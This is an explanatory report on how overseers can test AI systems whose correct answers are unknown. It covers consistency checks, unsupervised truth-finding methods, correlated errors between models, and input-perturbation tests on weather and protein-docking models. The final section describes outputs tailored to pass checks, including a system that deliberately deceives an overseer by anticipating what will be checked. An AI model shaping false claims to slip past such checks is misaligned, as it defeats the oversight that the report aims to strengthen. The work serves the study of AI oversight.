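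Fluri and colleagues conclude that such failures make a model's forecasts "inherently untrustworthy". That conclusion seems too strong, because the chess program contradicts itself and still beats every human player. A contradiction proves that the system made an error, but the overseer also has to ask whether anyone else would make fewer errors.

The low failure rate for bail is not very reassuring either. Each suspect's record contained only a few facts, and a model can be consistent about a few facts by following a simple rule, even a bad one such as denying bail to everyone, which would have produced no failures.

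### Measuring inconsistency as a betting profit

Violations of different rules are hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore measured every violation by arbitrage, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. If the forecaster will bet at those odds, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever party wins.

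Paleka and colleagues used a slightly different bet, in which the trader changes the forecaster's probabilities and receives a payment that depends on the outcome. Moving an event's probability from p to r earns ln(r/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. In the election, the trader's best choice is to move both parties from 60% to 50%:

- on the party that wins, the trader gets ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182
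- on the party that loses, the trader gets ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223

The total is 0.041, about four cents, whichever party wins. This guaranteed profit is the inconsistency score. A consistent pair of forecasts, such as 60% and 40%, scores zero.

The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%, score about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

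The tests used ten rules, which covered negation, rewording, events that imply other events, several combinations of "and" and "or", and conditional probabilities. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed between 18% and 66% of the tests, depending on the rule and the set of questions.

The outcomes were all decided after the models' training data ended but before the analysis, so the researchers could check whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A positive correlation in the table means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to have larger errors.

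| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, two steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency about conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy. Consistency about negation, the simplest rule, correlated positively with accuracy on one set of questions and negatively on the other. These correlations compare whole forecasters, built from only eight models, so an overseer can't use them to decide which individual forecasts to doubt. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The same forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten rules.

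If inconsistency caused the inaccuracy, removing it should make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by repeatedly replacing inconsistent probabilities with the ones the trader would have chosen. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A forecaster can satisfy both rules perfectly by answering 50% to every question.

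### Current models

Newer models still contradict themselves, though how much depends a lot on the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were very consistent across different outcomes of a single event. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found much worse consistency when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched for news and answered each related question separately. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite had an average squared error of 0.047, which corresponds to missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. When three or more outcomes covered all the possibilities, their total was typically off by about 47 points.

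They then compared ways of repairing the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| Asking another language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | All |
| Averaging ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | About half |
| Training a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's written reasoning | −9.3% | Over 80% |

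The two methods that produced perfect consistency did less for accuracy than averaging ten runs. The trained model did best, but it lost most of its advantage when the researchers withheld the forecaster's reasoning, leaving an improvement of 2.7%. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but correcting it well requires evidence about which answer to change.

Improving accuracy seems to help consistency more than improving consistency helps accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced the arbitrage profit available from inconsistencies between them, although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

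In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on questions whose correct probabilities he could calculate. In one type of question, the model reads reports about a claim, along with the past record of a source that may be careful or careless. Suppose the model puts the chance that the source is careful at 70%, and the chance that the claim is true at 90% if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. It should then give the claim a 75% chance overall, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each probability separately, so the model could not see its other answers.

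On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.5 percentage points off the figure implied by its own answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 1.9 points off. Smaller models did worse. These results look far better than GPT-5.1's partly because the models are newer, but also because Potash gave them all the evidence they needed, while Yuan's forecaster had to search for it.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's answers mostly varied around a consistent value, so averaging several of them would reduce the inconsistency. Gemini's contradictions largely persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them.

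The measured size of a contradiction also depends on how researchers obtain the model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the open model Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule. The average violation was 0.122 when the model wrote out a probability and 0.293 when the researchers calculated one from the likelihood of its first word. An overseer who found the larger figure might be seeing a flaw in the measurement as well as in the model.

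### Searching for truth with consistency alone

If true answers never contradict each other, one might try to find them by looking for consistent ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied this idea to the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. They hoped to recover what a model had learned about a question even when it wrote a false answer.

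Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No". It records the model's internal activity each time and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the added word itself has less influence. It then looks for a formula that turns the activity into two probabilities, p for the "Yes" version being true and n for the "No" version. The formula should make this quantity as small as possible across all the questions:

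(p + n − 1)² + (the smaller of p and n)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the method from assigning 50% to everything. The method uses no information about which answers are correct.

On ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A similar formula trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's written answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but contrast-consistent search was no less accurate.

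The method divides the questions into two groups but does not show which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the labelling with the higher accuracy in their evaluation, though they also suggested a way to choose without them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can perfectly satisfy the constraint, which Burns and colleagues had assumed few features other than truth would satisfy. One such feature is whether a question has an odd number of letters. If p = 1 and n = 0 for odd questions, and p = 0 and n = 1 for even ones, the two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The quantity is therefore zero, which is as low as truth could make it.

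The proof shows that such a formula can exist, but not that the method will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with film reviews that the method normally sorted well into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs the method instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the method learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

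These results suggest that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. That feature may sometimes be truth, which would explain the original successes. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis of the original results showing that a standard technique with no consistency rule was 97–98% as effective. That technique looks for the direction of greatest variation. Later researchers tried to remove distracting features before the search. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that even after one is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

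### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by adding a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole collection of claims as true or false and gives the set of labels a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently predict each label after seeing all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. The method starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions this creates, and generally keeps changes that raise the score. It looks for simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being marked correct.

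The researchers trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with contrast-consistent search and with models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
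| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

They also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with professional human labels, though it did worse on maths and code.

Consistency contributed little to these results, so they don't show that it leads to truth. When the researchers removed it, the best results were often about as good, although the method became more likely to fail by giving every claim the same label. They consider mutual predictability the main reason for the method's success. Consistent answers can also often be wrong. In a separate task, human annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other, but only 60% were right, compared with about 80% for the method.

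Mutual predictability works only if the model already has the right concept and uses it readily. Wen and colleagues showed this with a deliberately impossible task, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that optimizing a model's coherence improves its accuracy when the model was already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. An overseer who doesn't know whether a system is reliable can't assume it meets this condition.

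*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods under less favourable conditions. These included a method related to internal coherence maximization that uses less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy, but not internal coherence maximization itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

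The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. People would use these methods where they don't have the correct answers to check against, so nothing would show them that the method had found the wrong feature.

### When different models agree

An overseer can also compare one system's answers with another's, though different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer about seven percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared basic design added about eight points. But some of the strongest overlaps had no obvious cause. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet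 they gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong.

The pattern also appeared outside multiple-choice tests. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their differences from a human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human, because an eccentric human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

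Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another's answers. The grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overestimates the accuracy of weaker models. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underestimates the accuracy of stronger models. If an overseer used an older, trusted model to check a better one, the older model would therefore flag some correct answers as errors and miss the errors that both models make.

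Gorbett and colleagues combined checks of agreement and self-consistency by giving pairs of models two opposite statements, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so they contradict themselves and the overseer can count six shared errors without knowing the right answers. In the other four, both models reject the true statement, and the overseer cannot distinguish their answers from agreement on the truth.

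Contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these joint errors in the models' ordinary answers, depending on the set of claims, after a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes". For classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the share ranged from 5% to 77%. The researchers had trained the classifiers on both statements in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. These classifiers accepted fewer false statements than the models did, but on most sets of claims, contradictions exposed less than half of the classifiers' remaining joint errors.

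### Failed and passed checks

If the overseer has correctly applied a rule of logic, a failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. When Potash found large inconsistencies in Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers, the direct answer was usually further from the truth than the one implied by the model's other answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the implied answer had the larger average error.

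In Potash's results, inconsistent answers also tended to be less accurate for all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Gemini's average error was equivalent to about 34 percentage points (for a true probability near 50%) when its answers were clearly inconsistent, and about 10 points when they were nearly consistent. Some such relationship is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, was off by about 6 points on the questions where its answers agreed almost exactly. Part of that error may come from how it interpreted words such as "usually", which Potash used in some questions instead of numbers.

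Whether contradictions reveal an error depends on what caused the error. If the system in the kidney example misread one table, its answer about that table will probably conflict with its other answers. But if it applies a mistaken assumption throughout, such as that the drug caused the effects of high blood pressure, its answers may not contradict each other.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the value of a pass. Suppose one in ten of the system's claims is true. True claims pass a set of consistency checks 95% of the time, failing only when a related answer is wrong. False claims pass 10% of the time if they come from a slip and 95% of the time if they come from a mistaken belief. If half of the false claims are slips, 52.5% of false claims pass, and a pass raises the chance that a claim is true from 10% to about 17%. Now suppose the developer removes most of the slips, leaving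 them as a tenth of the remaining false claims, while one in ten claims is still true. Then 86.5% of false claims pass, and a pass raises the chance to only about 11%. A failure is also less informative to the regulator, because it lowers the chance to about 4% instead of about 1%.

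## Can overseers test an AI system by changing its inputs and watching the response?

A system that applies one mistaken belief throughout can pass every consistency check. An overseer is more likely to expose the mistake by using outside knowledge of how an answer should change when the input changes. Suppose the regulator takes the patient records behind the kidney claim and randomly shuffles which patients are listed as having taken the drug. Shuffling removes any real link between the drug and kidney disease from the data. If the system still reports a tripled risk, it did not get that figure from the records.

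An overseer who changes an AI system's inputs and watches the response is running an experiment in Hill's sense, with the AI system in place of the patients. The overseer can also change an input gradually and look for a dose-response pattern, or remove something that a known mechanism requires and see whether the predicted effect stops.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have long used tests of this kind on programs whose correct output nobody knows. They call the method metamorphic testing, and Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace it to a technical report from 1998. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run both ways. In a large network, the tester may not know the length of the shortest path from A to B,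 but it must equal the length of the shortest path from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, it has a fault. The rotated chess positions were a test of the same type.

Some relations specify which way the answer can change instead of requiring an equality. For example, removing a link from the network can't make the shortest path shorter. But a program that always answered "7" would pass both tests.

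Liu and colleagues measured how many faults such tests catch. They took five programs and automatically made 4,733 faulty copies, each with one planted fault, such as a changed arithmetic operation. Students with three hours of training then wrote 99 valid relations. Some faults crash a program and need no clever test, so the researchers left those out of the score:

score = (faults caught by the relations − faults caught by crashes alone) / (faults caught by comparison with a correct program − faults caught by crashes alone)

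A score of 0 means that the relations added nothing, and 1 means that they worked as well as checking against the right answers. Using all the relations for a program gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the two methods ran partly different inputs. On average, three to six relations picked at random were enough to reach 0.9. Single relations were much less dependable, and 14 of the 99 scored below 0.1. Sets of dissimilar relations generally caught more faults than random sets of the same size, as we would expect if similar checks miss the same errors.

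The relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs. Still, *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) warns that catching planted faults and catching real ones are related but different abilities. The difference matters more for AI systems, whose errors may be spread across millions of learned numbers instead of confined to one line of code.

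The students also wrote 11 incorrect relations, which someone who knew the programs' specifications could usually spot in under a minute. An AI system that makes scientific predictions has no such specification, so the overseer has to rely on scientific theory to work out how the output should change.

### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Weather forecasting is a good place to try this kind of test because physicists know a lot about how the atmosphere responds to disturbances. Conventional forecasting programs solve equations of motion. Most AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model.

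Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, wanted to know whether one such model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, had learned anything like atmospheric physics. They started it from the average weather of a season. Left alone, the model would move away from that state, so they calculated the drift over one step and subtracted it every time:

next state = model(current state) − drift + any added heating

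drift = model(average state) − average state

Nothing changes without a disturbance, so any change must come from the disturbance. The averaged state was also smoother than any single day in the training data, so the model could not simply reproduce a day it had seen.

In one experiment, the researchers created an area of low pressure about five kilometres above the North Pacific but left the wind and temperature unchanged. In the real atmosphere, air would flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it flowed around the low. After one hour, the model had a wind of about 5 metres per second blowing inwards. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it ran almost parallel to the pressure contours. When the researchers repeated the experiment at the equator, where the effect of rotation is weakest, the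 wind turned more slowly.

Hakim and Masanam also placed low-pressure areas of different strengths in the subtropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals (normal air pressure is about 1,013) did not intensify, but stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. This fits meteorologists' view that a storm needs a strong enough initial disturbance. When they then removed all the moisture from the air, a storm died out instead of growing rapidly as it had before. Real hurricanes get their energy from the condensation of water vapour, which the model does not explicitly calculate.

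The other two experiments also produced the results that theory predicts. Heating of only 0.1°C a day near the equator produced a well-known pattern of tropical winds and sent waves towards higher latitudes over the following weeks. A disturbance over the North Pacific in winter grew into realistic storms, while the same kind of disturbance in summer produced much weaker ones.

The results are more convincing because Hakim and Masanam had expected the model to fail. They thought a local disturbance would immediately change the weather on the other side of the world, since nothing in the model's training prevented this. But they judged agreement mostly by whether the patterns looked right and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, so a model with the right patterns but the wrong strengths could have passed. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026)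 describes a stricter test, in which researchers find disturbances that grow strongly in an AI model called FuXi, then put them into a physics-based model and compare their growth.

Other tests have found physical errors in models that forecast well. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four newer AI models in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). These models produce ensembles, meaning many alternative forecasts for the same period. In the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from small swirls to larger ones. The three models that learned everything from data had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. The fourth model, NeuralGCM, reproduced it using physics equations for large-scale winds and learned components for the rest.

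NeuralGCM failed a different test. Tiny differences between forecasts should grow very fast at first (the "butterfly effect"). NeuralGCM's small-scale differences began more than ten times weaker than those in the physics-based ensemble and stayed weaker. The other three models began with differences that were already about as large as they could get, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how theirs would grow. All these results come from forecasts started on a single day in June 2021.

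An overseer who wants only a five-day forecast might reasonably ignore these failures, but they matter more to someone who uses the model to study weather that has never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent through a differentiable weather model to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would send it along a path like Hurricane Sandy's. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Nobody can compare that storm with observations, so confidence in it depends on whether the model responds correctly to changed conditions.

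### Weather beyond the records

Record-breaking weather tests an AI forecasting model on conditions outside its training data without anyone altering the inputs. AI models did poorly in early tests of this kind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for rare storms that turned suddenly. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), compared three AI models with the main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when the previous record was exceeded by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded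 that such models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even a perfect forecast could show this pattern. The three AI models each gave a single forecast, and training had pushed them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on each of ten days the evidence supports an even chance of 36°C or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. Under that training, the best forecast is 38°C every day. If we look only at the five days that broke the record by reaching 40°C, that forecast is two degrees too low every time. A forecaster who always says 40°C looks perfect, because the comparison leaves out the false alarms on the other five days.

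The choice of measure changes the result. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the physics-based model tended to do best when the researchers counted only days when a record was broken. The AI models generally did better on measures that also penalized false alarms. The AI models mostly missed records, while the physics-based model mostly predicted records that didn't happen.

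A fairer test uses ensembles and measures how much probability they assign to a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) did this for heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the forecast's lead time, were hotter than every member of the European centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the European centre's figure to 9–16%, though the AI models still scored better on extremes overall. Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar advantage for four AI ensembles on heat and cold records. For wind, the advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer-range forecasts.

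So the apparent failure on records came at least partly from the test, because Zhang and colleagues had selected cases by their outcome. An overseer can avoid this problem by choosing the inputs before seeing any responses and then scoring every response.

### Checking the shape of a molecule

Drug designers use docking to predict where and how a small molecule attaches to a protein. Researchers usually count a prediction as accurate if the distance between its atoms and their measured positions, by a kind of average, is within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre). But a predicted molecule can be in roughly the right place and still have an impossible shape.

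Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, wrote software that checks for this. It tests whether the molecule has kept its chemical structure, whether bond lengths and angles are within 25% of accepted limits, whether rings that should be flat are flat, and whether the molecule overlaps the protein. It also rejects shapes whose energy is more than 100 times the average for that molecule. The researchers set the limits so that nearly all experimentally measured structures would pass. They then tested five AI methods and two conventional ones on 85 well-known cases, with these results for the methods that placed the most molecules accurately:

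| Method | Accurate | Accurate and physically valid |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (AI) | 72% | 47% |
| Gold (conventional) | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind (AI) | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina (conventional) | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol (AI) | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock was the best method on accuracy alone, but both conventional programs, Gold and Vina, beat it when the validity checks were included. Gold and Vina had some advantage because the researchers specified roughly where on the protein to search, while DiffDock had to search all of it. On 308 newer cases that none of the AI methods had trained on, DiffDock's share of accurate and valid predictions fell to 12%, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for Vina.

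The checks rejected 45 of TankBind's 50 accurate predictions because of errors in the details of the molecule's shape, not its position. Some errors of this kind are easy to fix. Many more of the AI methods' predictions became valid when the researchers adjusted them with a standard physics calculation that lowers a molecule's energy, but DiffDock still did worse than the conventional programs.

PoseBusters can detect an impossible shape without the right answer, though it needs the molecule's identity. It can't show whether a possible shape is in the right place. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this by changing the protein.

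### Binding sites that should no longer work

Masters and colleagues tested four newer AI models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, that predict a protein's shape together with the position of a molecule attached to it. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged parts of CDK2 hold it in place.

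Researchers altered all 11 of the protein's building blocks that touch the ATP, in three ways. The first replaced them with glycine, the smallest building block, which removed most of what held the ATP. The second replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. The third replaced each with one of very different size and chemical character. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often the ATP would really stay bound.

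| Change to the binding site | Bound in the simulation | What the AI models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put the ATP in the site |
| Stripped (glycine) | 42% | All four kept it there |
| Filled (phenylalanine) | 0% | Two kept it fully inside, and the others still favoured the site |
| Reversed in character | 0% | All four kept it there, in much the same position |

Some predictions had atoms occupying the same space. The same thing happened with MEK1, a protein that was not in the models' training data. Three of the four models placed an inhibitor correctly in the original protein and hardly moved it after any of the changes.

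The researchers then altered 285 more proteins and tested AlphaFold3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% were accurate for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% still placed the molecule in its original position after the alterations. So in a large share of cases, a user could not have told from the confidence score that the site had been destroyed.

The stripped site is a weaker test than it seems. Masters and colleagues expected the ATP to leave, but in their own simulation it was bound 42% of the time, because it could still attach to the protein's backbone. So a model that kept it there was not clearly wrong. The filled and reversed sites are much better evidence, since ATP did not bind at all in those simulations. But the researchers simulated only their detailed examples, not the 285 proteins.

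Masters and colleagues also added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, a sugar. Each group removes one of the ways the sugar can bind to its protein and makes the sugar bulkier. In the simulations, the sugar was bound 91% of the time with no added groups, 81% with one, 6% with two and 0% with three or more. AlphaFold3 moved the sugar out gradually. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out completely after the first group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response, but this was too early according to their simulations. An overseer who checked only the direction of the response would have missed the mistimed response.

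When researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged end with increasingly positive ones, AlphaFold3 and another model, Boltz-1, eventually placed that end partly outside the binding site. The other two models' predictions barely changed. In the simulations, even the least positive version did not bind.

Part of the explanation may be an input that the researchers did not change. The models also use related proteins and known structures, which they retrieve from databases. Changing 11 building blocks leaves most of the protein unaltered, so the search very likely returned the same relatives as before, and the models may have received much the same evidence about where the molecule belongs.

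### Steering a model towards valid answers

Later models are far more accurate than those in the original PoseBusters study. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold3 placed 80.5% of molecules accurately on a revised version of the 308-case test, and 93.2% when given the binding site. Masters and colleagues give 38% for DiffDock without the binding site and about 60% for Vina with it. The gains don't come only from memorization. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold3 and two other models each placed more than half of 557 molecules accurately on a coronavirus protein, although researchers measured these structures after the models' training data ended. The same models missed common changes in the protein's shape. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding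 methods* found that accuracy still depended strongly on how similar a case was to the training data.

Physical validity has improved in a different way. These models start with atoms in random positions and refine them in many small steps. At each step, software can check for overlapping atoms and bonds of the wrong length, then push the structure towards a valid one, without retraining the model. Boltz-1x is Boltz-1 with this steering added, and *Co-folding, the future of docking* found that more than 90% of the molecules Boltz-1x predicted passed PoseBusters. Boltz-1 without steering still had serious problems.

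In the same study, steering did not fix errors about where a molecule binds. The tests covered 17 sets of molecules, some of which bind at a protein's main site and others at a second site elsewhere. The models placed the first kind well, but generally put the second kind in the main site too, which is much more common in the training data. A steered prediction can therefore have perfect bond lengths and still put the molecule in the wrong part of the protein. Once developers build the checks into the prediction process, passing them is also weaker evidence of what else the model has learned.

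Steering can also target the response itself. *DeltaDiff* (2026) calculates how a mutation changes the forces between parts of a protein and uses the difference to guide the prediction. In three test cases, this produced more of the shapes expected of the mutant, which the unguided model had rarely generated. Three cases are too few to show how often the method would work, and its accuracy is limited by the simplified forces it uses.

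The remaining errors matter most when designers use one AI model to judge the output of another. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns that structure-prediction models often give high scores to bad designs because the designs resemble typical examples, even though some detail makes them unworkable. A designer who relies on these scores may spend months making proteins that never bind.

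### What the overseer has to know and control

All of these tests require predicting in advance which way the output should move. Established science provides that prediction for a destroyed binding site or a hurricane without moisture. For the kidney claim, the regulator can't demand that predicted risk rise with the dose, because the question is whether the drug harms kidneys at all. A rise wouldn't settle that question either, since a confounder could have produced it.

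Shuffling the records avoids this problem because the regulator can work out the expected result by arithmetic, without a theory of kidney disease. The regulator could also plant an effect by choosing a drug with no link to kidney disease, marking randomly selected users as having the disease until their risk has doubled, and checking whether the system reports a doubling. Repeating this with effects of different sizes would show how large an effect has to be before the system finds it, much as planting faults in a program shows which ones its tests catch.

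The regulator must also control every input that could reveal the answer. If the records contain the drug's name, the system may draw on what it has already learned about the drug, just as the protein models could draw on related proteins from a database. Replacing names with codes would help, though a distinctive pattern of prescriptions might still identify a drug.

Passing would show that the system reads the records and can measure an association in them, but not that the drug causes the disease. If high blood pressure produced the original association, shuffling the records would remove it too.

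### When the theory may be wrong

If a model's response differs from what the theory predicts, the theory may be wrong, as it was with Semmelweis's handwashing. The overseer can estimate how likely this is from how well established the theory is for the test conditions.

Suppose the overseer starts out 70% confident that the model will respond correctly and 90% confident that the theory is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree whenever at least one is wrong, they will disagree 37% of the time. The model is right and the theory wrong in 7 of those 37 percentage points, so a disagreement lowers the chance that the model is right from 70% to about 19%. If the overseer is 99% confident in the theory, the chance falls to about 2%. If the overseer is only 60% confident in the theory, it falls to 48%, and the overseer learns little from the test about which of them to believe.

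The theory has been disputed for tropical winds. In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues found in a simple simulation that the history of temperatures was enough to recover the winds at every latitude, though the temperatures had to be much more accurate near the equator. In 2000, a study with a more detailed simulation found that recovering tropical winds would require unrealistically accurate temperatures.

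Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran this kind of test on four AI weather models. They let each model run for 30 days, until its forecast no longer tracked the real weather. For the next 30 days they replaced its temperatures with the correct ones every six hours and checked whether its winds improved. The tropical winds improved in two of the models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC. Diggikar and colleagues conclude that this confirms Charney's claim.

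The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers inserted error-free temperatures, so the result may not conflict with the 2000 study's objection that the required accuracy was unrealistic. The models also learned from reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models had helped to produce, so they are not fully independent of the theories they might be used to test. The four models also responded differently. GraphCast, made by Google DeepMind, responded least and became unstable when the researchers corrected its temperatures at all 37 heights. It was stable only when they left out the top 11.

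A response that contradicts theory can still be a good reason to investigate further. Hakim and Masanam suggest using AI models to try out many hypotheses quickly, then testing the most promising ones with physics-based models. For tropical winds, researchers could also compare the recovered winds with balloon measurements that were not used to produce either the training data or the temperatures.

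## What happens when a system can shape its outputs to seem plausible?

Passing PoseBusters is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct when software has steered the prediction towards valid shapes. Other checks can lose value in a similar way when outputs are tailored, meaning shaped to pass a check whether or not they are true. Tailoring raises the check's false pass rate, so an overseer who measured that rate before the outputs were tailored will trust a pass too much.

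Outputs can become tailored to seem plausible in three ways. Developers may train the system on human approval, which makes whatever reviewers like more common in its outputs. The system or its user may generate many candidate answers and keep the most convincing. Or the system may deliberately deceive the overseer by working out what the overseer will check and shaping a false claim to pass those checks.

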